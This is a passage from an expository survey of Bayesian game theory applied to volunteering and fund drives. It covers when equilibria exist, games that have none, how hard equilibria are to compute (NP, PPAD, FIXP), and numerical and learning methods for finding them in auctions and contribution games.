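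They illustrate the idea with two people and a job that one volunteer can do, worth 1 to each. Each person's cost lies between zero and some limit above 1, and each thinks that the other's cost follows a truncated normal distribution centred on their own. If their standard deviations differ, no common prior can produce both beliefs. As in the volunteer's dilemma with independent costs, each acts if their cost is at most the chance that the other does not act. The cutoffs t₁ and t₂ must satisfy

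t₁ = Pr₁(the other's cost exceeds t₂) and t₂ = Pr₂(the other's cost exceeds t₁),

where Pr₁ and Pr₂ are the beliefs of a person exactly at the cutoff. The right-hand sides change continuously with the cutoffs, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees a solution.

With costs up to 2 and standard deviations of 1 for Ann and 2 for Ben, her cutoff is 0.586 and his is 0.699. If both standard deviations were 1, both cutoffs would be 0.635, and if both were 2, the cutoffs would be 0.659. The theory gives no probability that the job gets done, because there is no agreed distribution of costs. The common prior is therefore more useful for predicting outcomes than for ensuring that an equilibrium exists.

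Kojevnikov and Song require the variance of each belief to be above 1/4, and a narrower belief shows why. Suppose Ann's belief about Ben's cost has a standard deviation of 0.2, and Ben's cutoff is 0.5. If her own cost is 0.3, she thinks there is only a 17% chance that Ben will leave the job undone, so she waits. If it is 0.7, she thinks the chance is 84%, so she acts. A higher cost makes her more willing to volunteer because it is strong evidence that Ben's cost is also high. Her best reply is therefore no longer a cutoff strategy, and Athey's single crossing condition fails. Such a game can still have an equilibrium, since Kojevnikov and Song's theorem does not require strategies to rise or fall with type.

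### Games without an equilibrium

Simon constructed a game with three players and two actions each that has no measurable equilibrium. Nature tosses a coin for every integer, which gives a row of results that is endless in both directions. Player One cannot distinguish the row from its mirror image about position 0, and Players Two and Three cannot distinguish it from its mirror image about the point halfway between 0 and 1. Each player thus considers at most two rows possible. But if the other row that One considers possible were the actual one, Two would consider a further row possible, and so on. Two reflections, one of each kind, shift the row by one place, so with probability 1 this chain never ends.

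The payoffs are a variation on matching pennies in which Two and Three want to match One, while One wants to differ from them. Every chain has an equilibrium. Combining these into strategies for the whole game requires choosing a starting point in each of uncountably many chains, and no explicit rule can do this. The resulting strategies exist only by the axiom of choice and are not *measurable*, so they have no well-defined expected payoffs. Simon therefore regards the existence of equilibria in this game as partly a philosophical question.

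*A game with no Bayesian approximate equilibria* (Hellman, 2014) uses only two players and two actions. A variant that Amanda Friedenberg and Martin Meier published in 2017 is the easiest to follow. Ann's type is an infinite sequence of coin tosses, and she is certain that Ben's type is the same sequence without its first toss. She wants to match his action if the first toss is tails and do the opposite if it is heads. Ben reasons in the same way about a type of Ann with one more toss removed. To choose an action, Ann would have to know whether the number of heads in an infinite sequence is odd or even.

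Randomising does not help. For each type of Ben, one type of Ann wants to match his action and another wants to differ from it. The first is indifferent if Ben chooses a particular action with probability 1/2, and the second if he chooses that action with probability 2/5. He cannot make both indifferent, so at least one of them must play a single action with certainty. Hellman's original game does not have even an approximate equilibrium, because whatever measurable strategies the players use, some type can gain more than a small fixed amount by deviating.

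That result leaves open whether such types might be rare enough to ignore. *A Bayesian Game without epsilon equilibria* (Simon and Tomkowicz, 2017) shows that they need not be. In its three-player game, whatever measurable strategies the players use, at least one player can raise their expected payoff, calculated before types are drawn, by more than 1/1000 by changing strategy.

In these games, each type considers only a few of the others' types possible, but there is a continuum of types overall. The variant with endless rows violates Kojevnikov and Song's condition because each type is certain of a single state and type of the other player, and no probability distribution can give positive weight to each of uncountably many possibilities. A donor who knows only their own value, and whose beliefs about others are spread smoothly over a range, satisfies the condition.

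An equilibrium can exist even when the condition fails. For example, the condition fails if Ann and Ben read the same survey estimate of a project's quality, which can take any value in a range. They still have an equilibrium in which they treat each estimate as a separate game and share the cost equally whenever the estimate is high enough. Hellman and Levy show that, when types consider only finitely or countably many states possible, a measurable equilibrium exists whatever the payoffs if and only if a countable list of yes-or-no questions can generate every event that may be common knowledge. The survey meets this requirement, since questions such as "is the estimate above 0.3?" suffice, but the chains in Simon's game do not.

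### Testing whether gifts rise with type

Researchers can test for equilibria in which gifts rise with type even though they cannot observe types. In *Testing for Monotone Equilibrium Strategies in Games of Incomplete Information*, Hsu, Li and colleagues (2026) infer the type for which each observed action would satisfy the condition for a best reply. They assume that types are independent draws from one distribution, that all players use the same strategy, and that some smoothness conditions hold. Under these assumptions, a strictly rising equilibrium can explain the data exactly when the inferred types rise with the actions. A rejection means that at least one assumption fails or that people are not playing such an equilibrium, but it does not show which.

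The paper uses data from auctions for asphalt paving contracts. The test did not reject rising strategies in the data where earlier work had found no collusion, but it gave evidence against them where earlier work had detected a cartel.

For public goods, the test is often powerless. Hsu and colleagues consider a donor whose payoff is v·Ω(total) − b, where b is the gift, v the private value and Ω a known benefit function. At the best gift, an extra dollar must bring an expected benefit of one dollar, so the implied value is

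v = 1/E[Ω′(b + S)],

where S is the sum of the others' gifts and Ω′ is the benefit of the next dollar to a donor with v = 1. If each extra dollar adds less than the last, a larger gift always implies a higher value. Every possible set of gifts then passes, including gifts from people who are not optimising at all.

The test can fail only if, over some range, each extra dollar adds more benefit than the one before. Suppose that the others always give 1 in total, and that Ω′ is 0.25 when the total is 2 and 0.5 when it is 3. A gift of 1 then implies a value of 4, and a gift of 2 implies a value of 2, which contradicts an equilibrium in which gifts rise with value. Benefits of this kind are plausible for goods that are of little use until they reach a certain size.

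A project with a fixed cost is the extreme case, but its benefit jumps, so this formula does not apply. For a fund drive with refunds, the same reasoning gives v = x + P(x)/P′(x), where P(x) is the chance that the drive succeeds when a donor pledges x. In the increasing equilibrium with a cost of 1, each donor pledges 1/6 + v/2, and the formula becomes v = 2x − 1/3, which recovers the donor's value. In the equal-shares equilibrium, pledges never fall as value rises, but everyone who pledges gives the same amount, so there are no larger and smaller pledges to compare.

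## How hard an equilibrium is to find

A theorem can guarantee that a fund drive has an equilibrium without identifying the pledges. Finding one is a separate computational problem. The input is each player's possible types, the players' beliefs and the payoffs, and the output is a strategy for every player that satisfies the equilibrium condition.

Trying every strategy soon becomes impossible as the number of possible values and pledges grows. Suppose Ann and Ben each value a project at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and can pledge any multiple of 0.1 from 0 to 1. A pure strategy assigns one of eleven pledges to each of ten values, so Ann has 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion. Only 184,756 of these never lower the pledge as the value rises. Testing whether one of them is a best reply to itself takes about 1,100 multiplications, so a laptop could test them all in seconds. But with 100 values and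 101 pledges, there are about 9 × 10⁵⁸ such strategies, which is too many to test.

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input. They call a problem NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one.

### Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists

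In a two-player game without types, a computer can look for a pure equilibrium by checking every pair of actions. Private types make this much harder. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002) proved in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* that deciding whether a Bayesian game has a pure equilibrium is NP-hard, even in symmetric two-player games where all types are equally likely.

The hardness proof translates a known NP-hard problem into a game. Suppose a health service wants to know whether it can serve every village by opening k clinics from a list of candidate sites, each of which serves certain villages. In the game, each player has k equally likely types and names either a site or a village.

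| Ann names | Ben names | Ann gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clinic | A clinic | 1 | 1 |
| A clinic | A village it serves | 2 | −3k |
| A clinic | A village it does not serve | 1 | 3 |
| A village | A village | −3k | −3k |

If k clinics can serve every village, each player can name a different one of them for each type. Anyone who names a village then has at least a 1/k chance of meeting a clinic that serves it, and so loses 3/k or more on average. Naming a clinic earns 1, so this is an equilibrium. If k clinics are not enough, any k clinics that Ann names leave some village unserved, and Ben can earn 3 by naming it. Conitzer and Sandholm show that having players name villages does not produce a pure equilibrium in this case either.

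The types in this game have no effect on payoffs. They only let Ann vary her choice in a way that Ben cannot predict, as if she rolled a k-sided die.

Fund drives avoid this difficulty when values are independent and pledges are in whole cents, because Athey's theorem guarantees a pure equilibrium. But that equilibrium may be one in which nobody gives, and a fundraiser wants to know whether there is a better one. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that it is also NP-hard in general, even in two-player games with known payoffs, to decide whether some equilibrium gives the players a total payoff above a given level, or whether there is more than one equilibrium.

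### Finding an equilibrium that must exist

Every finite game has a mixed equilibrium, so the problem is to find one. Christos Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD for problems of this sort. They can be pictured as a maze of one-way corridors in which each room has at most one way in and one way out. Someone who starts in a room with no way in and keeps walking must eventually reach a dead end, but the maze can have more rooms than anyone could visit. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is as hard as finding the end of such a path.

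Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players. *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (2025) summarises how researchers extended this result from exact equilibria to increasingly rough approximations.

Another problem is that exact equilibria can involve irrational numbers. In the volunteer's dilemma with three neighbours and costs uniform between 0 and 2, the cutoff of about 0.536 is exactly 4 − 2√3. With six neighbours, the cutoff is about 0.365, and its exact value cannot be written using only whole numbers, arithmetic and roots. Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced the class FIXP, which covers exact solutions of this kind, and proved that finding an exact equilibrium of a three-player game is FIXP-complete.

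Even approximate equilibria can be hard to find when types are private. For two players with known payoffs, an algorithm finds an equilibrium to within a fixed error in slightly more than polynomial time, so this problem is unlikely to be PPAD-complete. *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (Rubinstein, 2014) proves that the problem with private types is PPAD-complete for some fixed error and a fixed number of actions per player. The proof starts from a hard game with many players, split into two groups that interact only with each other. In the two-player version, each player represents one group, and her type determines which member she plays. This reverses Selten's idea of treating each type as a separate player.

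### What makes an auction hard

Researchers have studied the complexity of first-price auctions more closely than that of any other Bayesian game. In these auctions, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Like a higher pledge in a fund drive, a higher bid is more likely to succeed but costs more.

The hardness proofs use bidders to carry out computations. One bidder's probability of bidding high represents a number, and another bidder's best reply performs an operation on it, such as subtracting it from 1. The second bidder must respond to the first without affecting the first bidder's choice.

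If bidders may hold conflicting beliefs, the proof can arrange this by making the output bidder certain that everyone except the input bidders has a value of zero. Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions*, used such beliefs to prove that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete and finding an exact one is FIXP-complete. Values in their model are continuous, but bids come from a finite list. They also give an efficient algorithm for a fixed number of bidders and bids when the value distributions are piecewise polynomial. When values are discrete too, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete, according to *On the Computation of Equilibria in Discrete First-Price Auctions* (2024).

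*Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proves that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-hard when values are correlated. The proof needs some bidders to act as inputs that influence others, the outputs, without being influenced in return. This is difficult with a common prior, because two bidders who might compete both take each other into account. The proof therefore arranges the bidders in layers, so that each serves as an output much more often than as an input and nearly ignores the effects of being an input.

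*On the Complexity of Mixed Equilibria in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) shows that finding an approximate mixed equilibrium in these auctions is PPAD-complete, even with only three possible bids. The proof adds a group of auctions that makes one bidder copy another's behaviour without changing the copied bidder's incentives.

The problem becomes easy when all values are independent draws from one continuous distribution. In *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions*, Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues (2026) describe the strategy all bidders share by the values at which the bid jumps from one level to the next. Their algorithm guesses the expected payoff of a bidder with the highest possible value and works out the jump points from the top down. A wrong guess puts the lowest jump point in the wrong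 place, which shows whether to raise or lower the guess.

| Bidders' values | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Conflicting beliefs | PPAD-complete to approximate an equilibrium |
| Common prior, correlated values | NP-hard to decide whether a pure equilibrium exists; PPAD-complete to approximate a mixed one |
| Common prior, independent values from different distributions | Open |
| Common prior, independent values from one distribution | Efficient algorithm |

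Budgets can also make equilibria hard to find in simple auctions. In a second-price auction for one item, the winner pays the highest competing bid, and bidding one's true value is best whatever the others do. Shimizu's *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) studies bidders with budgets who face several such auctions and choose how often to take part, so spending on one item affects all the others. Finding an exact equilibrium is FIXP-complete even though all bids and budgets are known. A spending cap links a donor's pledges to several projects in the same way.

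### Why gifts differ from bids

Donors benefit when others give more, whereas a higher bid hurts the other bidders. In some contribution games, this shared interest among donors guarantees that a pure equilibrium exists and that there is a way to reach it.

Suppose there are no refunds, and donor i's payoff is vᵢ·B(G) − gᵢ, where G is the total given and B is a benefit function common to everyone. Dividing this payoff by vᵢ changes none of the donor's decisions, so each donor in effect maximises B(G) − gᵢ/vᵢ. Now consider the function

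Φ = B(G) − (g₁/v₁ + … + gₙ/vₙ),

averaged over all combinations of types under the common prior. If one type of one donor changes gift, Φ rises exactly when that type's expected payoff rises. With finitely many types and gifts, the strategies with the highest Φ are therefore a pure equilibrium. If types improve their gifts one at a time, the process must stop at a pure equilibrium, because Φ cannot rise for ever.

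Game theorists call such a function a potential. It exists even when values are correlated, where deciding whether an auction has a pure equilibrium is NP-hard. Not every first-price auction has a potential, because some with only two bidders and independent values have no pure equilibrium, as Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues note.

The potential does not limit the number of steps, and the process may stop where nobody gives. The argument also doesn't work with refunds, because each donor's payment then depends on what the others pledge.

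A pure-strategy equilibrium may also fail to exist without a common prior. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Carol could each do a job that is worth 1 to each of them and costs 0.5 to do. Ann is certain that Carol can't do it, Ben is certain that Ann can't, and Carol is certain that Ben can't. If Ann acts, Carol waits, so Ben acts, and Ann would do better to wait. If Ann waits, Carol acts, so Ben waits, and Ann would do better to act. In the only equilibrium, each acts with probability one half.

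The same circularity arises in public-goods games on networks, where people benefit only from certain neighbours' contributions. Papadimitriou and Peng (2021), in *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks*, study benefits that flow one way, as when a city upwind cleans its air. Everyone has the same known payoff, and one neighbour's contribution gives the full benefit. Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete, and finding a mixed one is PPAD-complete. If benefits flow both ways, a pure equilibrium always exists and is easy to find.

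Do Dinh and Hollender (2024), in *Tight Inapproximability of Nash Equilibria in Public Goods Games*, use free riding to build logic gates. A person with two upstream neighbours contributes exactly when neither of them does, so the person acts as a NOR gate, and any digital circuit can be built from NOR gates. If a contribution costs half of its benefit, having everyone contribute is an equilibrium to within an error of one half. Do Dinh and Hollender prove that finding an equilibrium with any smaller fixed error is PPAD-hard, under a strict definition in which players use only actions whose payoffs are within that error of the best.

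If players' beliefs may conflict, finding an equilibrium of the ordinary volunteer's dilemma is as hard as in the network game. Everyone benefits from the job, but each player can be certain that only particular others are able to do it, and these beliefs can reproduce any one-way network.

Several details change the difficulty of network games:

- Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Computing Equilibria in Binary Networked Public Goods Games*, found that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete for yes-or-no contributions, but easier on some networks and for some payoffs.
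- Yang and Wang (2020), in *A Refined Study of the Complexity of Binary Networked Public Goods Games*, give efficient algorithms for networks that resemble trees.
- Deligkas, Gutin and colleagues (2025), in *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks with Constraints on Sharing*, limit how many neighbours a contributor can share with. A mixed equilibrium is easy to find if the limit is one and PPAD-hard to find if it is two or more.

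All of these papers assume known payoffs. Comparable hardness results for funding games with private types and a common prior appear to be missing.

### Equations for the simpler games

Many funding games have enough structure that a few numbers describe the unknown strategies. In the volunteer's dilemma with ten neighbours and costs uniform between 0 and 2, the only unknown is the cutoff, which solves c = (1 − c/2)⁹. The right-hand side falls as c rises, so there is one solution, and a computer can find it by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Twenty halvings locate the cutoff to within one millionth.

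Repeatedly replacing the cutoff with the best reply to it works less well. Starting from 0.5, it gives 0.08, 0.71, 0.02 and 0.92, because more people want to act when they expect few others to, and fewer do when they expect many. Moving only halfway towards the best reply each time gives 0.288, 0.267, 0.271 and 0.270, the last of which is the solution to three decimal places.

When private incomes enter payoffs in a suitable form, finding an equilibrium only requires finding each player's average gift. Freitas and Maldonado could likewise compute an equilibrium of quadratic funding with 200 donors because each donor had only two possible weights.

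When pledges rise continuously with value, finding an equilibrium means solving differential equations. In the fund drive with two donors, the slope of the pledge at one value depends on the pledge at another value, that of a partner whose pledge would just complete the project. A computer can solve for the two values together, starting with the lowest-value donor who pledges and a partner with the highest value. With uniform values and a project that costs 1, starting from a lowest value of 1/3 gives the pledge 1/6 + v/2, where v is the donor's value. Other starting points can give other equilibria, so the equilibrium found depends on the starting point chosen.

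### Iterated best response on a grid

A more general method is to start with any strategy, compute the best reply to it, then the best reply to that, and so on. If a strategy is its own best reply, it is an equilibrium.

The table shows this method applied to the game from the start of the section, which has refunds and a project that costs 1. Donors start by pledging their full value. If several pledges are equally good, a donor makes the smallest one. The columns show pledges at different values. Donors with values of 0.1 and 0.2 pledge nothing from round 1 onwards.

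| Round | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
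| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Round 8 repeats round 6, so the process never settles. But the strategies in rounds 6 and 7 are best replies to each other, so Ann and Ben are in equilibrium if she uses one and he uses the other. In that equilibrium, they split the cost 60–40, and the project goes ahead 24% of the time.

If donors instead break ties in favour of the largest pledge that does not exceed their value, the process settles on equal shares after six rounds, and the project goes ahead 36% of the time. The tie-breaking rule therefore determines which equilibrium the computer finds here.

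Reeves and Wellman (2012), in *Computing Best-Response Strategies in Infinite Games of Incomplete Information*, saw the same behaviour without a grid. Their algorithm computes exact best replies for two players whose strategies consist of straight-line pieces. In one of their examples, two producers in a supply chain each ask for part of a fixed sum, which has the same structure as the fund drive. In fund-drive terms, the project costs about 0.45, and the iteration ends in a cycle where one donor pledges 0.25 and the other 0.20. The game also has an equilibrium in which pledges rise with value. The algorithm confirmed this equilibrium when started there, but did not reach it from their initial strategy.

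A grid can also distort the game. Reeves and Wellman used the Gambit software to solve a first-price auction with nine values and nine bids. In the equilibrium of the continuous version, everybody bids half their value. The solution for the grid was close to this, but bidders with two of the nine values had to randomise between neighbouring bids. On the computers of the time, finding it took 90 minutes, and a grid with eleven values and eleven bids took 23 hours. In another test, bidders chose only what fraction of their value to bid. When the fraction had to be a multiple of 5%, bidding 45% became an equilibrium as well as bidding 50%.

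### Near-equilibria and how to check them

Numerical methods usually return an ε-equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no type of any player can gain more than a small ε by changing action. In the two-person volunteer's dilemma, the exact cutoff is 2/3. If a program returned 0.7, ε would be 0.05, because someone with a cost of 0.7 would get 0.30 by acting and 0.35 by waiting. The average loss over all costs would be only 0.0006, so a reported ε means little unless we know whether it is the largest loss for any type or the average.

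A small ε does not guarantee that an exact equilibrium is nearby. In the earlier contribution game, a project costs 1.5 and each donor values it at 1 with probability q and otherwise at 0. If q is 0.74 and donors give 0.75 when they value the project, each gift loses the donor 0.01 on average. This is therefore an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.01, and it funds the project 55% of the time, but in the only exact equilibrium nobody gives anything. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues distinguish weak approximations, in which players have little to gain by deviating, from strong ones, in which the strategies are close to those of an exact equilibrium. The complexity class PPAD describes the difficulty of finding weak approximations, and FIXP describes the difficulty of finding strong ones.

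Checking strategies against only some alternatives can make them look closer to equilibrium than they are. Bosshard, Bünz and colleagues (2018), in *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification*, call this the false precision problem. Their extreme example is an auction program that allows only bids of zero, which immediately reports a perfect equilibrium because bidders have no other bid to try.

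Menezes and colleagues' rising rule for a project without refunds fails in the same way, because it is an equilibrium only if nobody considers paying the whole cost. To catch such errors, Bosshard and colleagues search for strategies quickly in a simplified game, then check the result against every possible bid in the original game.

The check must also cover values between the grid points. In the fund drive with independent values, the payoff from a given pledge is linear in the donor's value. The best available payoff is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex. Over any range of values where the strategy prescribes the same pledge, the loss is therefore greatest at one end, and checking both ends is enough. Bosshard and colleagues derive an upper bound on ε for much more complicated auctions, also assuming independent values.

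### Learning algorithms

In newer solvers, simulated players improve their strategies gradually. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (Bichler, Fichtl and Oberlechner, 2022) divides types and actions into a grid and stores each strategy as a table of probabilities, one for each combination of type and action. In every round, each player shifts probability towards the actions that have done best against the others so far. An earlier method by Bichler's group trained neural networks against each other and needed a separate check of the result, which took a lot of computation.

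The new method finds equilibria of standard auctions with identical bidders in seconds, and they closely match known formulas. Bichler and colleagues also tested it on all-pay auctions, in which losers pay their bids too, as donors to a failed project lose their gifts when there are no refunds. If the method converges to a pure strategy, that strategy is an equilibrium of the grid version. For single-item auctions, the strategy is also close to an equilibrium of the continuous game, if one exists.

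Nothing guarantees in advance that the process will converge. In matching pennies, where one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to differ, similar algorithms cycle instead of converging. The success of such algorithms on auctions does not contradict the hardness results, which concern worst cases. *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (2023) makes this distinction for games with few stages and simple actions, which learning can solve easily even when theory offers no formula.
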